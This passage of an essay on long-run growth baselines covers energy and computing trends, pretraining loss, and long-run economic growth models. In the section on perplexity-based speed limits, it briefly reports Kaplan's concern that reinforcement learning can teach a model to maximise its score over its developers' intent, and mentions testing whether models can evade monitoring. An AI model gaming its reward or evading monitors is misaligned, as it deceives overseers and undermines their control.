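where T is the average surface temperature in kelvins, 288 is its present value, P is the power people release and S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 122,000 terawatts. Murphy uses growth of 2.3% a year because it comes to a factor of ten each century. Starting from 19 terawatts, the formula gives these results:

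| Years from now | Power | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 190 terawatts | 0.1 °C |
| 200 | 1,900 terawatts | 1.1 °C |
| 300 | 19,000 terawatts | 11 °C |
| 400 | 190,000 terawatts | 76 °C |

After 400 years the average temperature would be about 91 °C, close to the boiling point of water. The warming would come from waste heat rather than greenhouse gases, so clean fusion power would have the same effect. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat because they mostly use energy that would have arrived anyway, but growth at this rate would require all the available sunlight in under 400 years. Moving industry into space would avoid the heat problem, but most people would call leaving the planet a break in itself.

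Murphy also argues that economic growth has to end. If energy use stops growing and output doesn't, energy must become a smaller and smaller share of spending, unless its price rises. Eventually one rich person could afford the entire supply of something nobody can live without, and he thinks the price would rise long before then. This resembles the weak-link argument about output, with energy as the essential task. Economists can reply that energy's share may fall a very long way before this limits growth, and the American record since 1973 supports them so far. The heat limit is much harder to dispute. It means that a steady 2% rise in energy use, which looks like a very ordinary trend, can continue on this planet for only a few more centuries.

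### The falling cost of computing

Measuring change by energy use alone would miss the rise of computing almost entirely, because computing grew fastest in the decades when energy use per person stopped growing. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported in 2011 that the number of calculations a computer could do with a given amount of electricity had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), William Nordhaus, the economist who also studied the price of light, compared performance on standardized calculations from people working by hand through mechanical calculators to modern computers. Depending on the standard used, performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, which is 41 to 46 doublings. Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Progress had been slow until then,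 and most of the doublings came afterwards, roughly one every year and a half to two years. He also found that official price statistics had understated the improvement, as they had with lighting.

Nordhaus measured the performance of individual machines, whereas Martin Hilbert and Priscila López added up the capacity of all machines worldwide. In a 2011 paper in *Science*, they estimated that general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year from 1986 to 2007, storage by 23% and two-way telecommunications by 28%. World output roughly doubled over those 21 years, while computing capacity grew more than ten-thousandfold.

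Computing for AI has grown faster still. The research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computation used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In early 2026 it estimated that the total computing power of the world's AI chips had been growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
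|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use since 1973 | about 1.9% | 37 years | 370 years |
| World output in 2026 | 3.1% | 23 years | 230 years |
| General-purpose computing, 1986–2007 | 58% | 18 months | 15 years |
| All AI chips since 2022 | 230% | 7 months | 6 years |
| Computation for training leading models | 300–400% | 5–6 months | 4–5 years |

A thousandfold rise in energy use or output would be transformative by nearly anyone's standard. Computing capacity, however, rose a thousandfold in the fifteen years between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, and then did so again. Judged against that trend, a forecast thousandfold rise in the capacity of AI chips by 2033 would be ordinary, and a slowdown would be unusual. If computing capacity grew by only 3% a year from now on, a normal rate for the economy, that would be the sharpest break in the series since the 1940s.

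Computation has the same main weakness as energy, because people use both to get something else. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, a model from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. Growth of four- to fivefold a year would have taken the largest training runs past 10²⁷ by 2026. These Claude models used less than a tenth of that computation, yet they are far more capable than GPT-4. Better methods made up the difference, much as better refrigerators did for energy.

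This also affects rules that use computation as a threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If McCandlish's figures cover all of a model's training, most of those Claude models would fall below that threshold. The danger is that powerful models can fall below a limit that once seemed low enough to cover them. US export controls in the 1990s had the reverse problem, because ordinary computers came to exceed a fixed speed limit.

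### Kurzweil's curves and Bostrom's objections

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known argument that curves like these point to a transformation. Moore's law, on the number of components that fit on a chip, held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted progress in computing, communications and biotechnology and found that performance in each doubled every couple of years or so. He called this the law of accelerating returns. He then estimated how much computation a human brain performs and extended the curves to see when machines would overtake it. He calculated that by 2045, the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He chose 2045 as his date for the singularity, a change so fast and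 deep that it irreversibly transforms human life.

As Bostrom points out, Kurzweil expected general progress to accelerate steadily. His singularity occurs when an ordinary trend crosses a threshold without any break in the trend, much as life expectancy might gradually rise to 500. Other writers, such as the novelist Vernor Vinge, expected a sudden jump once machines could improve themselves.

In 2007, Bostrom doubted that the exponential trends would last another four decades. Nearly two decades later, growth in AI computing has sped up. The trends may not last until 2045, but so far they have held up better than a sceptic would have expected at the time.

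He also objected that Kurzweil had hand-picked his technologies. Computing and biotechnology were improving quickly, but many other fields were not. To judge the overall pace of technology, Bostrom preferred economic growth, which weights every innovation by its economic importance. The world economy has also grown roughly exponentially since the Industrial Revolution, but its doubling time is about 20 years. The choice of measure matters because a quantity that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold over 40 years, while one that doubles every 20 years grows fourfold.

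Bostrom's remaining objection is that if technology as a whole has been improving exponentially, progress now must be vastly faster than it was long ago, which he thought far from clear. Smil, for example, considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history. That decade brought the first public power stations, the petrol-driven car and the discovery of radio waves, none of which would be captured by measuring calculations per dollar.

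The objection about hand-picking is the strongest of the three, and it holds for technology in general, as Jones's point about transistors also shows.

The objection is weaker when the goal is to forecast AI, because computation is one of the main inputs to AI systems. Growth in computing has since produced machines that solve open problems in mathematics, which no one would have predicted from an index of output.

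### Predicting text as a measure of capability

Computation is an input, so a natural next step is to measure what machines can do with it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, contains an unusually long internal record of this kind. The record tracks how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

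A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e^L, so L is also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on code from its own codebase that it holds back from training.

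GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Few people would guess from these percentages that the first model could hold a conversation and the second could do original mathematics. Pachocki says nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

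In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about half a year at the new pace and about three years at the old one.

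A sevenfold change of pace is close to Cotra's tenfold threshold for output, but the baseline here is less than four years long and comes from one company. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the jump is more simply explained by OpenAI catching up. The company had widely known trouble scaling up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Pachocki's own account is fairly similar, since he attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the work.

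If the whole fall in loss on Cotra and Denain's two lines had been spread evenly from late 2022 to November 2026, the rate would have been roughly 0.05 a year, twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one. The pace has clearly been high in 2026, but a few months of data aren't enough to tell whether it will last.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the curve's shape might be an artifact of the measurements. Thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely. The post also raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made in 2024. That would make the old trend look too flat and the later acceleration too large.

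Other measures of capability put the break at a different time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, when its pretraining loss was hardly changing. One of Epoch AI's four metrics, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration. METR found that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The "twice" and "seven times" figures describe different companies and different quantities, so they don't conflict.

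METR is better known for its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. Hours are easier to interpret than loss. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks behind such charts are too tidy, because testers favour work that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He points to internal OpenAI data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The data cover only four months at one company, but they come from actual work.

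Loss also has a minimum above zero, because some text is unpredictable however good the reader is, and nobody knows what that minimum is. Pachocki expects that near the minimum, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A trend baseline for loss would then show a slowdown just as capability was rising fastest. The happiness ladder has a similar problem near its top, although its limit is known to be 10.

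### Limits set by perplexity

Pachocki published the record partly because he wants AI companies to use perplexity as a common measure for safety. Each company would commit to stop at an agreed limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people had made a specific improvement in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On November 30, 2026, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further and proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as the suggested measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

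The argument for perplexity is that it has stayed useful longer than the alternatives. Tests that challenged GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4, and most of today's tests would make little sense for those older models. Perplexity still distinguishes new models from old ones. It also works the same way whether people or machines did the research, which matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could bring rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

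Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. His objections are to using it as a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from how well it does. Kaplan compared the two companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

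| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, and that much of the 22-point gap between their scores came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, so a falling limit would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also improved at nearly identical losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

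Kaplan also expects a limit to change how companies behave. They would have a reason to make the number look better without making their models safer, an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. They might also rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers risky because a model trained on badly designed tasks can learn to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers intended. A company that paused at the limit could use the time to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit was raised.

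He would rather combine several measures: testing the capabilities of finished models, testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and having outside auditors work inside the companies. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. These measures cover more of what matters than loss does, but they bring back the problem Pachocki was trying to solve, since capability tests become less useful over time and auditors have to use judgment.

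Pachocki had already listed the omission of later training among perplexity's weaknesses, and he never proposed using it alone. The remaining dispute is over how far later training can improve a model whose pretraining has stopped improving. Pachocki describes later training as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created, which suggests that the gains eventually run out. OpenAI's history suggests that they can continue for a long time. By thezvi's reading of the chart, loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and most of the company's progress in that period came from later training. If so, a limit on loss at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

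## Choosing whose experience and which centuries count

For any quantity, what counts as ordinary also depends on whose figures someone averages and over which years. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers one company for about four years. Estimates of world output cover every country for ten thousand years, but a world average can hide the places where change starts, and there are no economic records for most of that period.

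### The world, the leading country and the median person

Britain's early industrial growth hardly appears in world figures. Around 1800, Britain had about 10 million of the world's 900 million people. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that it still produced only about 5% of world output in 1820. A rise in British growth from 1% a year to 2% would therefore have added 0.05 percentage points to world growth, far too little to detect in estimates for that period.

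World population is no better as a guide. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) lists growth of 0.58% a year from 1800 to 1850 and 0.40% from 1850 to 1875, when civil wars killed tens of millions of people in China. Someone following that series would have seen a slowdown just as railways and factories were spreading across Europe.

The same goes for a fast-growing sector. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Christiano imagines an automated sector that doubles every year or two. He estimates that when it reaches 10% of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to overall growth, and a year or two later about 10.

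Following the leading country or sector would give an earlier signal, but people can usually identify the leader only in hindsight. Several regions before Britain, including the Dutch Republic in its golden age, grew unusually rich for a few generations and then stopped getting richer. A fair record of leading places has to include them too.

The choice also affects which trend appears. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year since about 1870, so a steady rate looks ordinary there. World growth sped up for much of that time because more countries were industrializing. Catching up can transform lives without producing anything new to the leading countries. For example, the forum post *GDP per capita in 2050* projects that China's output per person will rise from $19,000 to $43,000 by 2050. That would be an enormous change for more than a billion people, but it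 would bring them only to about the French level when the post appeared.

Neither kind of average describes a typical person. According to the same post, output per person is about three times the median income. If the richest tenth of people receive half of all income, and their incomes triple while everyone else's stay the same, the average doubles and the median doesn't change. There are almost no good long-run records of median income, but most people in the nineteenth century lived in Asia. In Rijpma's scores, most of the improvement in India and China comes after 1950. If we judge by the typical person's life, the Industrial Revolution may have arrived well over a century after its usual starting date.

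### Weighing the past by births

Another way to decide whose experience counts is to weight every life equally. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 117 billion people had been born by 2022. Births are calculated by multiplying population by an assumed birth rate, using population estimates for several dates and assuming steady growth between them. On this count, 83% of all births came before 1750 and 13% after 1850.

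For nearly everyone born before 1750, a growing economy was outside ordinary experience. Output per person grew by about 0.03% a year between 1000 and 1700, or about 2% over sixty years. At 2% a year, it more than triples in the same time. So the steady growth that a trend baseline treats as normal is unusual by the standards of most human lives.

The total of 117 billion is probably too high. The Bureau assumes 80 births a year per 1,000 people until the year 1, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 10 to 12 years. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a personal project, found no documented population with a life expectancy that low over a sustained period. It uses 24 years for farmers and 30 for foragers, and arrives at 66 billion births, with a range of 55 to 82 billion. (The Bureau's table also seems to contain an error in the other direction. It lists 1.1 billion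 births for the 42,000 years before 8000 BCE, but a population growing from 2 million to 5 million over that time would have about 11 billion at the Bureau's own birth rate.)

Half of all births came before about 190 CE by the Bureau's count, and before about 1121 by that of Random Lives. But even on the lower count, 72% of births came before 1800. Foragers before 10,000 BC account for about 95% of human history by time but only about 5% of births, so weighting by births instead of time mainly shifts attention from foragers to farmers.

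Counting births overstates how much of human experience was pre-industrial, because perhaps half of all children then died before the age of five. Counting years lived corrects for that. Roughly two-thirds of all the years people have lived came before 1800, based on the figures in Random Lives.

How much this should matter depends on the purpose. Someone asking how strange a future would be by the standards of human life has good reason to count every life equally. A forecaster looking thirty years ahead has much less reason to do so, because a farmer's experience in the year 1000 is poor evidence about an economy with research laboratories.

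### How people come to see change as normal

People tend to take their baseline from their own lives. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured decline from there. As stocks shrank, each generation started from a lower baseline, so a large loss over a century looked like a series of modest ones. He called this shifting baseline syndrome.

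*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared people of different ages or lengths of experience. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction. The pattern was strongest for natural resources such as fish (22 of 23 measures) and weaker for climate (24 of 31). In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did.

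Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result without regard to its size or statistical significance, so their review shows that the pattern is common but not how large it is. Many of the studies also asked participants how much the environment had changed. Older people would report more change even if nobody's standards had shifted, because they have been watching for longer.

All this evidence concerns environmental decline, so applying it to economic growth is a guess, though a reasonable one. If the guess is right, people who grew up with antibiotics and electric light take both for granted and judge new technology by what it adds, so people will tend to underrate any transformation that takes longer than a lifetime.

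Expectations about the future have changed over longer periods too. Bostrom summarizes the economist Robert Heilbroner's thesis that they have gone through three phases. Through all of prehistory and most of history, people expected material conditions to stay as they were. From the early eighteenth century, people in the industrializing world came to expect science to improve these conditions. Since roughly the Second World War, they have seen the future as the product of impersonal forces that bring hazards as well as benefits.

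Heilbroner's evidence for the earliest phase is that the papyri and clay tablets of ancient states never mention the prospect of material change, even for the rulers. That view was sensible at the time, because technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice without records covering many centuries. In the eighteenth century, people moved from a baseline of no change to one of steady improvement. The post-war change had more to do with whether they welcomed that trend. Steady improvement has therefore seemed natural for only about three hundred years, and at first only in a few countries.

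### Which years to extrapolate

The choice of period can change a forecast more than any disagreement about technology. Bostrom's projection of an almost fiftyfold rise by 2100 extends the growth of the previous half-century, and other periods give very different answers:

| Period extended | Growth per year | Output in 2050 (2007 = 1) | Output in 2100 (2007 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1700 | 0.15% | 1.07 | 1.15 |
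| Three decades before 2007 | 3% | 3.6 | 16 |
| Twentieth century | 3.7% | 4.8 | 29 |
| Half-century before 2007, as Bostrom projects it | 4.3–4.6% | 7 | almost 50 |

Much of the gap between 16 and 50 comes from the 1950s and 1960s. On Maddison's figures, world output grew by about 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 and about 3% a year afterwards. The half-century includes much of that boom, which ended before the three decades began.

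Researchers can't determine the right period from the data alone. A long period averages in conditions that no longer hold, but a short one can make a boom look like normal growth. Some researchers have tried to avoid the choice by fitting a single model to the whole record.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled history as a few long periods, or growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate. He used DeLong's estimates of world output, with newer figures for prehistoric population, and went back to 2 million BC. His simplest model adds up exponential terms:

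y(t) = c₁ · 2^(t/τ₁) + c₂ · 2^(t/τ₂) + …

Here y is world output, each τ is the doubling time of one mode, and each c sets how large that mode was at the start. The faster modes are present all along but begin as a tiny share of output, so for a long time the slow mode makes up nearly all of it and growth looks constant. Eventually a faster mode overtakes the slow one, and the whole economy grows at the faster mode's rate.

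A plain sum of modes makes each transition fairly abrupt, so Hanson needed an extra mode to fit the gradual industrial transition. His preferred version needed only three modes because it combined them with the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), which can also produce gradual transitions. A large value of a gives a sudden switch, and a value near zero gives a slow one.

| Mode | Plain sum | Preferred version |
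|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Doubles every 230,000 years | Doubles every 224,000 years |
| Farming | Every 860 years, dominant from 4700 BC | Every 909 years, dominant from 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | Every 58 years, dominant from 1730 | Not needed |
| Industry | Every 15 years, dominant from 1903 | Every 6.3 years, dominant from 2020 |

In the preferred version, each mode grows more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it, so a trend baseline works well within a mode but fails at the transition to the next. Both versions fit the data with an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve.

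Hanson asked what another transition would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. In the preferred version, output would double every one to three weeks. In the plain sum, the possible doubling times run from about 18 days to 4 years. The width of that range shows that a handful of past transitions is weak evidence about the next one. When he used the preferred version to date the next transition, it gave 1976 and 1996, which had both passed before he wrote. The preferred version also projected that world economic growth would rise slowly towards nearly 12% a year, but growth has fallen since then.

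### Kremer, Roodman and hyperbolic growth

Kremer's model has no separate modes. Growth accelerates because of a feedback between population and ideas, which works in three steps:

- Output is Y = A·p^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is less than one. Land is fixed, so income per person falls as more people share it.
- Population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. Better technology therefore leads to more people instead of richer ones, and population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.
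- Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person.

Together these imply that population grows at a rate of g·p / (1 − α), which is proportional to population itself. The historical data fit this only loosely. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.06% a year from 170 million in the year 1 and by 1.8% a year from 2.5 billion in 1950, so a population fifteen times as large grew more than thirty times as fast. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those with larger initial populations had faster growth in both technology and population. That test relies less on the exact dates of ancient estimates, but it has very few cases.

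A quantity whose growth rate rises in proportion to its size becomes infinite on a particular date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and announced, tongue in cheek, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

David Roodman applied the idea to world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. Without the random shocks he included, his equation is

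dy/dt = a·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, a·y^B. The growth rate is constant if B is 0 and proportional to y if B is 1, as in Kremer's model. If B is above 0, the growth rate keeps rising and becomes infinite in finite time. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

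Roodman showed that fairly standard economic models produce explosive growth if technology responds to investment. If a society doubles its workers, machines and skills, output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples, which leaves four times as much to invest. In his example, every input then triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold. Textbook models avoid this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people invest in it.

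He takes the infinite output as a sign that the equation stops working at some point and that long-run growth is unstable, not as a forecast. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

A worked example shows what the acceleration baseline implies today. Let growth now be 3% a year and B be 0.55. The growth rate r then follows dr/dt = B·r², so 1/r falls by 0.55 every year. It starts at 33.3 and has to fall to 3.3 for growth to reach 30%, the threshold in some definitions of explosive growth. That takes 30 / 0.55, or about 55 years, by which time output has grown by a factor of 10^(1/0.55), or about 66. With continuously compounded rates, the path looks like this:

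| Years from now | Growth per year | Doubling time | Output (now = 1) | Output at a steady 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 23 years | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 16 years | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.8% | 8 years | 7 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 17% | 4 years | 24 | 4.5 |
| 55 | 30% | 2.3 years | 66 | 5.1 |

One equation produces every row in this table, so no row is a break from a baseline of accelerating growth, even though growth has risen tenfold against a baseline of the last century. For the first twenty years, an observer would struggle to tell accelerating growth from a strong period of ordinary growth.

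The reference events also look smaller against the acceleration baseline. On a chart scaled to fit Roodman's curve, the farming and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle ripples on a long-term climb". If that is right, the events that define "transformative" were themselves close to ordinary. But Roodman's own results suggest that the industrial revolution was unusual. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even when he included the earlier growth in the fit.

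### How historians estimate ancient output

Both kinds of model depend on figures for centuries in which nobody measured output. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400, Maddison's figure for a year's subsistence. According to Hanson (2000), a later version of Hanson's paper, DeLong filled gaps in output per person using a relation between income and population growth that seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950. The early output figures in these series are therefore mostly population estimates converted into dollars.

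The population estimates have few independent sources. Kremer and DeLong both rely on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison drew heavily on it for his estimates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). McEvedy and Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In a paper hosted by Equitable Growth, DeLong cautioned that his population figures were not correct just because they agreed with other authorities.

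Figures for ancient Rome depend on a handful of prices. The magazine Asterisk traced the figures used by the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, to a 2009 paper by Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen. They had one wheat price for Roman Egypt from a span of about a century, and three sources for unskilled wages. They estimated that the average person consumed the equivalent of 680 kilograms of wheat a year. If subsistence takes 390 kilograms a year and costs $400, 680 kilograms is worth about $700.

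The economic historian Gregory Clark called Maddison's figures before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". He had evidence from medieval England, where labourers in the 1440s earned several times subsistence. The Maddison Project later replaced its British estimates. Defenders reply that putting numbers on the past forces historians to state their assumptions, and this correction supports their argument.

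Better records would not close the gaps in price indexes. On conventional figures, American real wages rose about 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus calculated that the true rise was roughly 40-fold to 190-fold if many other goods improved as lighting did. With a 190-fold rise, working back from modern incomes would put Americans in 1800 well below subsistence.

### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

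Garfinkel concluded that the evidence for hyperbolic growth before the modern period is very weak. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also found that archaeological data, including population estimates based on radiocarbon dates, are weak evidence against a smooth acceleration. He accepts that growth rose sharply in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a smooth acceleration that began with farming.

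The population estimate for the year 1 shows how fragile the long trend is. Depending on which figure one uses, growth either sped up or slowed down afterwards:

| Source | Population in the year 1 | Annual growth before (from 10,000 or 8000 BC) | Annual growth after (to 1500 or 1650) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 170 million | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Random Lives | 232 million | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Population Reference Bureau | 300 million | 0.05% | 0.03% |

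Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the figure for the year 1 could matter a great deal, and that real errors might be larger. But he argued that people who discard unreliable data should return to what they believed before, which for him was continuous acceleration with a lot of noise. A model with three separate modes has more adjustable numbers, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. He thought it fitted the period since 1500 badly, although that period has the best data. He also thought the belief in discrete revolutions rests on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects elsewhere.

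Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, Kremer's value, when any B above 0 leads to runaway growth. Garfinkel's fit to population data up to 1700 put B between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes both constant growth and growth that eventually explodes, so the data are consistent with either. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over.

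Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries fits the data since 1500 just as well as a smooth curve does. Farming societies differed from industrial ones in their energy sources, transport, education and research, and all of these changed within a few hundred years. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also boosted population after 1500, and this one-off event could look like part of a smooth curve. He still rated the two accounts as about equally plausible.

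Garfinkel seems right about the data, and his critique is a good reason not to use Roodman's curve to predict dates. But it doesn't make steady growth the only reasonable baseline. By every account, growth rose enormously around the Industrial Revolution, and it probably did with farming too. Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, that a history of separate growth modes would still allow for another, faster one this century. He concedes that his case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker without the smooth acceleration. One or two past jumps provide little evidence about when the next would come.

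### The slowdown since about 1960

The decades with the best data fit an acceleration baseline worst. Roodman's fitted curve becomes infinite around 2047. With B at 0.55, it implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth fell well behind the long-run trend during the twentieth century, and that the acceleration reversed over the last fifty years.

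Kremer's model suggests why growth left its old path. In the model, higher output supports a larger population, which produces more ideas and raises output further. In the twentieth century, families in richer countries had fewer children even though they could afford more, so higher output no longer led to faster population growth. Kremer's fuller model includes this effect. If lower fertility is the main cause, growth will not return to its old path unless something else turns output into more researchers, which AI might do. Roodman adds that economically important ideas may be getting harder to find, and that poor countries can catch up only once.

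The slowdown in growth since 1960 is stronger evidence against continuous acceleration than its length suggests. It covers only six decades out of twelve thousand years, but in a theory where growth depends on the size of the economy, doublings matter more than years. World output has doubled about three times since 1960, about as often as population, the best available proxy for ancient output, doubled between 3000 and 500 BC. The slowdown also counts against the preferred version of Hanson's model, in which growth should still be rising.

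Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that the current one could be a pause of a century or so. Christiano also expected acceleration to resume eventually, although he gave stagnation a higher probability because it had already lasted for decades. The present is exceptionally slow compared with a baseline of acceleration, but unremarkable compared with the last century.

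### When growth began

Researchers also disagree about when the pre-industrial period ended. The usual view is that growth began with the Industrial Revolution, around 1800. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) describes several competing views. One group of economists dates Western Europe's divergence from the rest of the world to about 1500. Another finds slow, steady growth in British output per person from 1270. Kremer's figures imply that growth had been positive but extremely slow for hundreds of thousands of years.

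Bouscasse and colleagues estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870, meaning how much people could produce from given amounts of land, labour and capital. They worked mainly from wages and population, which have some of the best records for the period. Their simplest equation is

w = φ + a − α·l

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, l is the logarithm of the population, a is the logarithm of productivity, and φ and α are constants. If productivity stays the same, a larger population on the same land means lower wages.

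English history between 1300 and 1630 fits that pattern closely. Plagues halved the population by 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity can hardly have changed. Over the seventeenth century, wages rose above the level the old pattern would predict for the size of the population, which in this equation requires higher productivity.

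Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. By these estimates, growth began two centuries before the usual date and well before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, whose reforms some economists credit with starting it. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land, as coal and steam replaced energy sources that people had to grow.

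Hardly anyone alive in 1700 could have noticed that productivity was growing. At 2% a decade, it rose by about 8% over a forty-year working life, far less than wages swung after the plagues. The phase of optimism about science that Heilbroner describes began roughly a century after the growth did.

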